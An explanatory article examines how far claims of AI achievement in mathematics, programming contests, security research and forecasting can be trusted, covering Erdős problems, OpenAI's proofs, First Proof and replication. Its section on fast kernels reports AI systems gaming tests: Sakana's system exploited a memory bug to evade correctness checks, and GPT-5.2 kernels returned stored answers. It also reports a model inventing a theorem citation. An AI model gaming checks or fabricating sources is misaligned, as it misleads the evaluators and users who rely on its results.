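Two months later, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that they had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. A machine check could have confirmed that the proof was correct, but not that it was new. By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728. This time nobody found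 an earlier one, and Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to certify the proof.

### Counting solved Erdős problems

Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems and warns against treating it as a scoreboard. The problems range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone has tried, so solving ten neglected problems may be worth less than resolving one famous conjecture. Some problems listed as "open" may already have been solved, because many have never had a thorough literature search. People also tend not to report failed attempts, which makes the successes look more typical than they are.

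A problem marked open on Bloom's website may already have been solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, but some of these had been solved years earlier. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini model, run on 700 problems marked open, had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Erdős also stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. A formal proof may therefore solve the version on the website without answering the question Erdős had in mind.

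In May, a separate DeepMind team reported that its most capable agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Most such reports give a less useful count of the problems attempted. The team tried only problems already written in formal logic, which makes the results easier to check, but the 353 may not resemble the rest of Bloom's list.

### The unit distance proof

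On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the unit distance problem, one of the best-known Erdős problems. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square form four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit-sided equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, or more exactly that it is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

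An internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The original proof gave no explicit value for δ, according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in a forum thread posted by tedsanders, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. Mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks.

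OpenAI released the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians, reportedly including Bloom, discussed its correctness and importance and gave a streamlined version. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote there that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathematicians like these can judge things that Lean can't check, including whether a result is new and whether it matters. In October 2025, by contrast, the expert who knew what "open" meant commented only after the announcement.

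The reviewers were not fully independent of OpenAI, which had solicited their comments. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician who is not involved with the company but whom it consulted to verify the proof. Another contributor, Jacob Tsimerman, called the construction "really impressive" in May and announced in July that he was leaving academia to join OpenAI. His move makes later evidence from others more valuable, though it does not mean his judgment in May was biased.

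Such evidence came quickly. Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of the unit distance result that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. A Lean expert quoted by skybrian looked at the public code and found that it contained a proof. People had accepted the argument a month earlier.

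### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, this time with Lean certificates from the start. They included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebraic object determines the group it came from, and solutions to Erdős Problems 146, 180 and 183. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Because the same model was used for both the papers and the formal statements, the same misreading of a problem could appear in both, so a comparison of the two by someone else is especially important.

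The best evidence of novelty comes from specialists. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school on quantum parallel repetition, the subject of one of the ten results. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) began his response with "Wow" and wrote that this batch affected him in a way the earlier announcements had not. Review by someone with that background is much more likely than a machine check to reveal that a result is old or unimportant.

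Even a new theorem may owe its main ideas to earlier papers, which makes credit difficult to assign. OpenAI says that the system generated the mathematical arguments, and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's work and that of mathematicians. The company takes responsibility for the proofs being correct. But a model trained on published mathematics may rely heavily on other people's methods, and naming the model as the source does not give them credit. A certificate doesn't settle the question of credit, because it can be logically complete without citing anyone. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published in October, OpenAI committed to improving the citations in future releases.

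OpenAI estimated that the tokens (units of text) needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices, but its August announcement did not say how many problems the team had attempted. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that it was about 500. If so, the success rate was about 2%, and if each failure cost as much as the average success, about $200, the whole search would have cost about $100,000. Because the 500 figure is only a second-hand rumour, this calculation mainly shows how much the $2,000 estimate could leave out.

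### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved a singularity can form. OpenAI said the effort began on 1 September and used about 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours.

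OpenAI first announced the result on a call with reporters, without publishing the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had posted papers on closely related equations, with Lean files that anyone could check. So for a short time, outsiders could verify the related results but not OpenAI's more famous one. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, writes that OpenAI's verification in Lean took 17 hours.

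The certificates cannot settle who deserves credit. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI pursued a direction it had learned of from his and Alpöge's unpublished work, and has raised the possibility that private material from OpenAI's Codex played a role. OpenAI denies both. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said neither people nor AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was made public, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model had solved the related Euler problem by entirely different means. Buckmaster also says OpenAI pressed him over publication and authorship, which the company disputes.

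Similar proofs would not show copying, and even if the proofs differed, someone could have heard which approach looked promising. A hash of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, published in August, would have shown what they had by then, but not what OpenAI knew. Server logs might help, but OpenAI controls them. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao worried that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first, which may discourage mathematicians from sharing promising ideas.

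### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000, so OpenAI announced solutions or progress on 9.3% of them. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI therefore claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it gave the model.

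| Search | Problems tried | New results announced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9.3% |

The percentages do not measure progress from January to October, because the problems and the criteria for success differed. OpenAI's October set included some of the most important questions in mathematics, while DeepMind's searches drew on Bloom's list, which includes many neglected problems. The success rate also depends on how much computing each attempt could use. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its results. The zeta function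 result did not come from this standard procedure.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure, the model's design, its training or its failure rate, and so could not tell whether its ability extended beyond mathematics. The figure of 4,000 partly addresses the point about failures, though it does not show which problems the model failed to solve. The other gaps remained, and Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. These gaps limit what outsiders can learn about the model from the release, but they are no reason to doubt the theorems, since a proof can be correct however the model found it.

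A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI had withdrawn no more papers by 12 November, when Xena's post appeared.

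None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches sign errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so one error would probably have occurred among them by chance. The withdrawals also show how errors can spread through the collection. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release, so a reader who wants to check it has to check those as well.

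By Xena's count, about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but the code does not always prove the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena's author considers the corollary impressive in itself and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. OpenAI seems to have released some files before the formalization was finished.

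By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements in many of the other files with those in the papers, though Xena's author had no reason to expect mismatches. A reader who wants to rely on one of these theorems can start by reading the few lines that state it, which is much less work than reading a 200-page proof.

The same gap between paper and machine-checked proof appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples,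 but the argument for that is only in the manuscripts.

Opinions differed about how original the October results were. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who called the zeta function proof "nothing much". The paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving the result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. These judgments can all be reasonable, because a surprising theorem can have a proof that uses mostly familiar methods.

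Understanding the proofs may take much longer than checking them. theHigherGeometer passed on one reader's impression that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and that people would need time to produce enlightening versions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases could use them for many other purposes, some practical. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, arguing in part that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson pointed out that the association does not represent the whole profession.

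### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Readable proofs arrived much faster for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released on 26 October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but under the hypothesis none could beat 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The refutation is an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. That can still be far too many steps to be practical, and the result does not settle whether P equals NP.

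Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean proof established the formal statement, but that statement has to define an algorithm and how to count its steps, and a mistake in either definition could change its meaning. A specialist can confirm the result from a short written proof without going through those definitions.

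Credit is less clear. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, but the date comes from Anthropic, and OpenAI's model may have found its own proof well before the company published it. The researchers who simplified the argument already knew the hypothesis was false, so their speed is poor evidence that the first proof was easy to find.

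## How far can competition results and official scorekeeping be trusted?

A developer that publishes a proof has usually chosen the problem, the date and the number of attempts. In a contest, the organisers write new problems, set a deadline and decide in advance how to award points. Human entrants work on the same problems, and their scores show how hard the problems were.

AI systems take part in contests on very different terms, which can all lead to the same headline. In an official entry, the system works under the organisers' rules and the organisers record the result. Sometimes the company runs its system on its own premises and the organisers only mark the answers. A company can also run its system on the published problems, mark the answers itself, and announce a score.

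### Two scores of 35 at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six perfectly, for 35 points out of 42. That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 students won.

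Google DeepMind's marks were official. The olympiad invited the company to take part, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI did not enter. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran its model on the problems under the students' time limits, without internet access or other tools. Former medallists marked the model's answers, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*.

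The choice of marker mattered because OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold that year. If an official marker had deducted one point for a gap in a proof, the score would have earned silver. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could look for gaps, but the olympiad does not publish its guidelines for deducting points. The score is therefore good evidence that the model could solve five hard problems, but weaker evidence that it would have won gold.

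OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. According to Willison, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that the IMO Board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been recognised. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had spoken to a board member before publishing and had waited until the award ceremony was over. The disagreement was mainly about courtesy to the students, but the delay allowed Google DeepMind to announce a score given by someone outside the company.

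Official marks apply only to the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute, any human involvement, or whether the results can be reproduced. Google DeepMind supplied some of this information itself. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the result for the company in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and a passage quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* discloses that the company gave Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. Students prepare in much the same way, so this was not cheating, but the model earned its score with help specific to this kind of problem.

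*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises a different concern about official certification. The olympiad publishes students' marks even when they score zero on a problem, but a company whose model does badly may be able to withhold the result. Unless the organisers list every AI system they marked, readers see only the scores that companies chose to announce.

### Full marks in 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first was Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei announced the same score for its system. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu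 said that the rules banned any human intervention and that the organisers marked its answers. Seven of the 666 students achieved full marks.

The timing protected the students' exam from leaks, but it left the companies responsible for ensuring that their AI systems worked without human help. The organisers could enforce the deadline remotely but could not check whether anyone had helped.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four leading models and that all four had scored 42, the maximum. His test was informal, with no official marking, and solutions may already have been online. Full marks still show that a model can match the best students, but if he was right, the olympiad can no longer rank the best models.

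### Programming contests

In programming contests, a computer does most of the marking by running each submitted program on hidden test cases and accepting or rejecting it. This leaves little room for argument about a missing step, so the important differences are in the number of attempts, the tools and the computing power.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini solved ten of them with a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second. The combined time is longer than the contest because the ICPC counts the minutes from the start of the contest to each correct solution and adds them together, plus 20 minutes for every rejected attempt at a solved problem. Willison notes that Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance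 and started ten minutes after the students.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. It could run code but not use the internet. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. Under ICPC rules, the eight rejected submissions would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's time. That would not have changed its place, because the rules rank teams by problems solved and use time only to break ties.

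The official judge's verdicts make it hard to dispute that the 12 programs were correct. The comparison with students is less exact. An ICPC team has three people and one computer, while OpenAI used an ensemble of several models. The five-hour limit restricts how much thinking a human team can do, but a company can do far more computation in that time by running more copies of its models at once.

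OpenAI entered an exhibition match against human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, a Japanese contest for the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. No human solved the third or fifth problem. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that scales up computation during the contest, without internet access, but his description did not include how much computation it used.

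OpenAI also sponsored the event, which makes the event less independent than the ICPC. But the system's slow progress on the two hardest problems is some evidence against a leak. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at them, and it needed about three hours to solve the first. A company that had seen the problems in advance would probably have done better early.

### The sealed answers of First Proof

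Contest problems differ from research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted by Scientific American, recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians". In February 2026, 11 mathematicians started First Proof to test research ability directly. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) contains ten questions from their unpublished work, most of them lemmas (minor theorems needed for a larger result). The mathematicians had already proved each one in roughly five pages or less.

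The organisers posted the questions on 5 February with encrypted answers, and promised to reveal the answers on 13 February. The encryption prevented entrants from reading the answers and organisers from quietly revising them after seeing the entries. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that she and a co-author had needed more than a week for her own problem (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). A human expert was therefore unlikely to solve it in time without AI.

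The questions and answers were not completely secret. The organisers had tried their questions on commercial models beforehand. They opted out of having the chats used for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. So at least the questions were on company servers before the contest, though nobody has shown that a company used them. Entrants soon found a sketch of a proof for the first problem on an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website. Hairer, who wrote the problem, had forgotten about the sketch. A proof nearly identical to the answer to the ninth problem also turned out to exist already.

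The organisers' own tests of public models produced two correct proofs, for the ninth and tenth problems. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company believed six had "a high chance of being correct". Within hours, mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of those six (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

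Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its proof of the second problem was wrong but still thought five others were likely to be right: those of the fourth, fifth, sixth, ninth and tenth problems. By mid-March, reviewers largely agreed. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system, although experts disagreed about one of those six. Together, the two companies seemed to have at least partly solved eight of the ten problems.

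OpenAI's first estimate was therefore too high by one, a modest error for proofs this hard to check. How the five proofs were produced is less clear. First Proof's rules barred mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them. OpenAI described its supervision as limited, yet its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training at the time. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that it first solved the tenth problem and the ninth, the one with an existing proof, and then at least three more as training continued. The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model.

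Public models did much worse than the companies' systems. The organisers solved two problems with them, and outside groups that built their own harnesses solved only one more. The companies may have had better models, better harnesses or more human help, and the first round gave no way to tell which. Google's team said its approach involved "absolutely no human intervention", but nobody outside the company had watched.

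### A stricter second round

The organisers of First Proof found some of the first entries almost impossible to check and could not always tell how much people had guided the AI, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. For the next round, they ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and received no further input once it had started. Only publicly available models qualified, and developers had to let First Proof publish their code and logs.

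The organisers gave each solution a random animal name and sent it to two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A solution with an error failed unless the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without showing them the correction.

The people who wrote the problems agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the project, including research funding for the referees, but did not go to the editors. Blind marking made it difficult for referees to favour a donor.

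A third round followed in October, and First Proof (2026) published the results in a press release. This time a wrong answer could receive a negative score, so a system could do better by leaving an answer blank than by submitting a wrong one.

| System | Solved, June | Cost, June | Solved, October | Cost, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness using several models) | 6 of 10 | $3,186 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
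| One query per problem to an OpenAI model | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | not entered | |
| Momus, from Princeton (harness) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | not entered | |
| Humanize (harness using an open-weight model) | not entered | | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

The OpenAI model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. ProofCouncil also changed its models between the rounds (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), so its improvement cannot be credited to the harness alone.

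Even with these controls, a technical fault affected the June comparison. ProofCouncil returned nothing for the sixth problem because OpenAI's servers repeatedly failed, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer came from a separate retry and passed. With that problem counted as a failure, ProofCouncil led six to five. The developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), leaves the problem out, which makes the score six to four. The organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it, which would make the score seven to five. Their October release seems to count it that way, since it describes ProofCouncil's score of nine as two more than in the previous round.

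The published costs show how much a score can depend on spending. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the single queries to the same base model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil did gain from its extra computation, solving nine problems to GPT-6 Astra's seven in October, but it cost about 52 times as much. Without the costs, a reader might take that gap as a difference between models.

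Expert referees also caught errors that a casual reader would miss. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author and derived the answer from it in a few steps. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved.

A solution could pass without being fit to publish. The second problem resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three systems passed by adapting his argument, two of them so closely that they kept its labels, and none credited him properly. The organisers write that they would have flagged a human for plagiarism, but under their rules a solution with correct mathematics could be rated no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations. For October they scored attribution separately, and judged that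 only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

The scores also don't measure how often models succeed at research mathematics in general. Before the second round, the organisers tried the problems on several models and excluded any that those models solved, which made the set harder than a random selection of lemmas. All the problems had short proofs that somebody already knew. With only ten problems, even a score of nine is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%.

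The later rounds were open only to public models, so they could not test the unreleased system that OpenAI used in February. They do show that by October a released OpenAI model could solve seven problems of this kind without human help.

### Picking the best result

A company can improve its score without cheating during a contest. For example, it can enter many contests and announce only the good results. If its system has a one-in-five chance of a medal in each contest, and the results are independent, ten entries give it an 89% chance of at least one medal. The announcement would be true, but readers would need to know how many contests the company entered to interpret it.

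Repeated attempts within a contest have the same effect. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 20 tries will produce at least one correct solution 88% of the time. In a programming contest, the judge identifies the correct solution and may add a time penalty for the others. In First Proof's first round, OpenAI's staff selected the solutions, so their judgment contributed to the score.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this kind of selection. They chose 68 open problems in advance, gave every model $300 per problem, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. A company running the same test privately could have announced the two solved problems and left out the 66 failures.

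### Flaws that the organisers planted

Failures are especially hard to count in security research, because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find and repair flaws automatically. The organisers had inserted flaws into copies of real open-source programs, so they could count how many of these the systems missed.

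Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first gave these as 77% and 61% of the total, which implies 70 planted flaws, and later as 86% and 68%, which implies 63. The systems missed 16 planted flaws by the first count and nine by the second. Organisers can change even a known total by deciding which test items should count.

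The total of 54 combines the results of several systems, so it overstates what a buyer could expect from any one of them. The ranking compares complete systems, meaning commercial language models together with the harnesses the teams built around them. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on how well the organisers imitated real mistakes.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These are better evidence that the methods work outside a contest but, like the CVE records credited to Anthropic or Aisle, they don't show what share of flaws was missed.

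### The top of a bug-bounty ranking

In June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its AI system ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Each company judges the reports about its own products, so XBOW could not award itself points. But entrants choose their own targets and submit as many reports as they like.

According to XBOW, its system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted about 300 more, which together made up around 40% of the reports. Roughly 200 reports duplicated other people's findings, a similar number were informative but did not require a fix, and others were still waiting for a decision. These figures support the claim that XBOW's system could find many real flaws in live products.

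XBOW's HackerOne ranking does not show that its system was the best hacker in the United States. The ranking adds up reputation points, mostly from accepted reports, so a system that works around the clock on hundreds of websites can outrank a person who finds a few very difficult flaws. XBOW also scored possible targets and directed its system to the most promising ones. That is a sensible way to find flaws, but it means that XBOW and its rivals were not compared on the same targets. Like the CVE catalogue, the leaderboard leaves out unsuccessful searches.

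XBOW described the discoveries as fully automated, but its security staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. That review probably removed some false alarms, so the acceptance rate reflects the work of both the system and its reviewers. DARPA's finalists, by contrast, had to work without human help.

### Forecasts of hurricanes

Every contest with prepared answers risks a leak, but forecasts avoid this problem because the outcome is not yet known. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released an experimental model for tropical cyclones and began supplying its forecasts to the US National Hurricane Center. The company reported that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day predictions were on average 140 kilometres closer to the storm's true position than those of a leading European model. Developers can adjust a model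 until it does well on past storms, so the 2025 season was a stronger test.

The Hurricane Center's scoring method is older than the AI models and also applies to its own forecasters. After a storm, its specialists review satellite images, aircraft measurements and other observations to work out the storm's "best track". The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same time. To compare models fairly, the center counts only the times when all of them issued a forecast. A developer cannot improve its average by skipping difficult storms, because a case removed for one model is removed for all of them.

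After the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, calculated preliminary errors for storm-track forecasts. Five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model were off by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 305 kilometres), compared with 360 (about 665 kilometres) for the Global Forecast System, the main American weather model. This strongly supports the claim that the AI model predicted that season's tracks well, but it is weaker evidence that the gap will stay as large, because the American model had an unusually poor year.

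The season had only 13 named storms, and many did not last long enough to test a five-day forecast. The center issues forecasts every six hours, so one long-lived storm can contribute dozens of cases, but successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. Several more seasons, including some in other oceans, would give a better estimate of the model's advantage.

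## What have outsiders found when they repeated a lab's test?

Replication means repeating a test or result independently of the people who first reported it, and it can take several forms. Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 80% of a set of programming tasks. An outsider could run the same model on the same tasks to check whether the figure is accurate, or write new tasks to check whether the model can program in general or only does well on that set. An outsider could also try to reach 80% with a different model to check whether the result depends on the developer's system.

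The meaning of a failure to reproduce a lab's result depends on what the outsiders changed. If the same model scores only 50% on the same tasks under the same settings, the announcement was probably wrong. If it scores 50% on new tasks, those tasks may be harder. If a different model scores only 50%, that is almost no evidence about the original claim, though a success would show that the developer's model was not the only one with the ability.

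### Sakana's fast kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could time them.

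Outsiders who tried could not confirm the speed-ups Sakana had claimed. By 24 February, the company had apologised and admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana had caught a similar exploit before the launch and discarded the affected results, but it missed this one.

Scaling Intelligence Lab made the test that Sakana used, and its *KernelBench v0.1* describes how such a trick can work. The test runs the PyTorch code, then the new kernel, and compares the two answers. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the computer gives it the same memory that PyTorch has just used, because the right answer is still there. It will also appear extremely fast.

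Sakana's researchers later ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had achieved "fake speedups of 50-120x". Part of the fall may come from losing tasks on which the system had made real gains, but the remaining improvement is far smaller than Sakana first announced. On a stricter test that the company built afterwards, the best speed-ups were about 2.5 times. Sakana AI's project page now carries the revised paper's abstract, which gives no speed-up figure.

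The problem persists in stronger models. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on 59 KernelBench tasks, with a filter that removed suspected cheating and solutions that only called existing PyTorch functions. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's average speed-up was 2.85 times with the filter and 5.34 times without it. Kernels that ignored their input and returned a stored answer came mostly from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three. Explicit instructions not to cheat did not reliably help, and in one set-up the number of GPT-5-mini's attempts flagged for cheating rose from 50 to 95. A language model did much of the flagging, so some labels may be wrong.

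The same researchers also calculated the fastest each task could run on the chip, and flagged any kernel that beat this limit by more than 10%. A reader could do this check without rerunning anything. But few of the cheating kernels were that fast, so a plausible speed is weak evidence that a kernel is legitimate.

An honest result can also come out lower when someone repeats the test. When the researchers reran one GPT-5-mini set-up with a slightly different prompt, its average speed-up fell from 1.56 to 1.22 times. A drop of a fifth is therefore no sign of misconduct. Sakana's critics had much stronger evidence because they could point to the fault in the code.

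### The Llama 4 that people could download

To repeat a test, outsiders need the model the developer tested, which is not always the one it released. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the world's best open-source model. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the released files and found that the model did worse than the Llama model it was based on. One of Shumer's collaborators later blamed some of the inflated scores on a bug in the evaluation code.

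In April 2025, Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The score put the model near the top of the ranking. But the version that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

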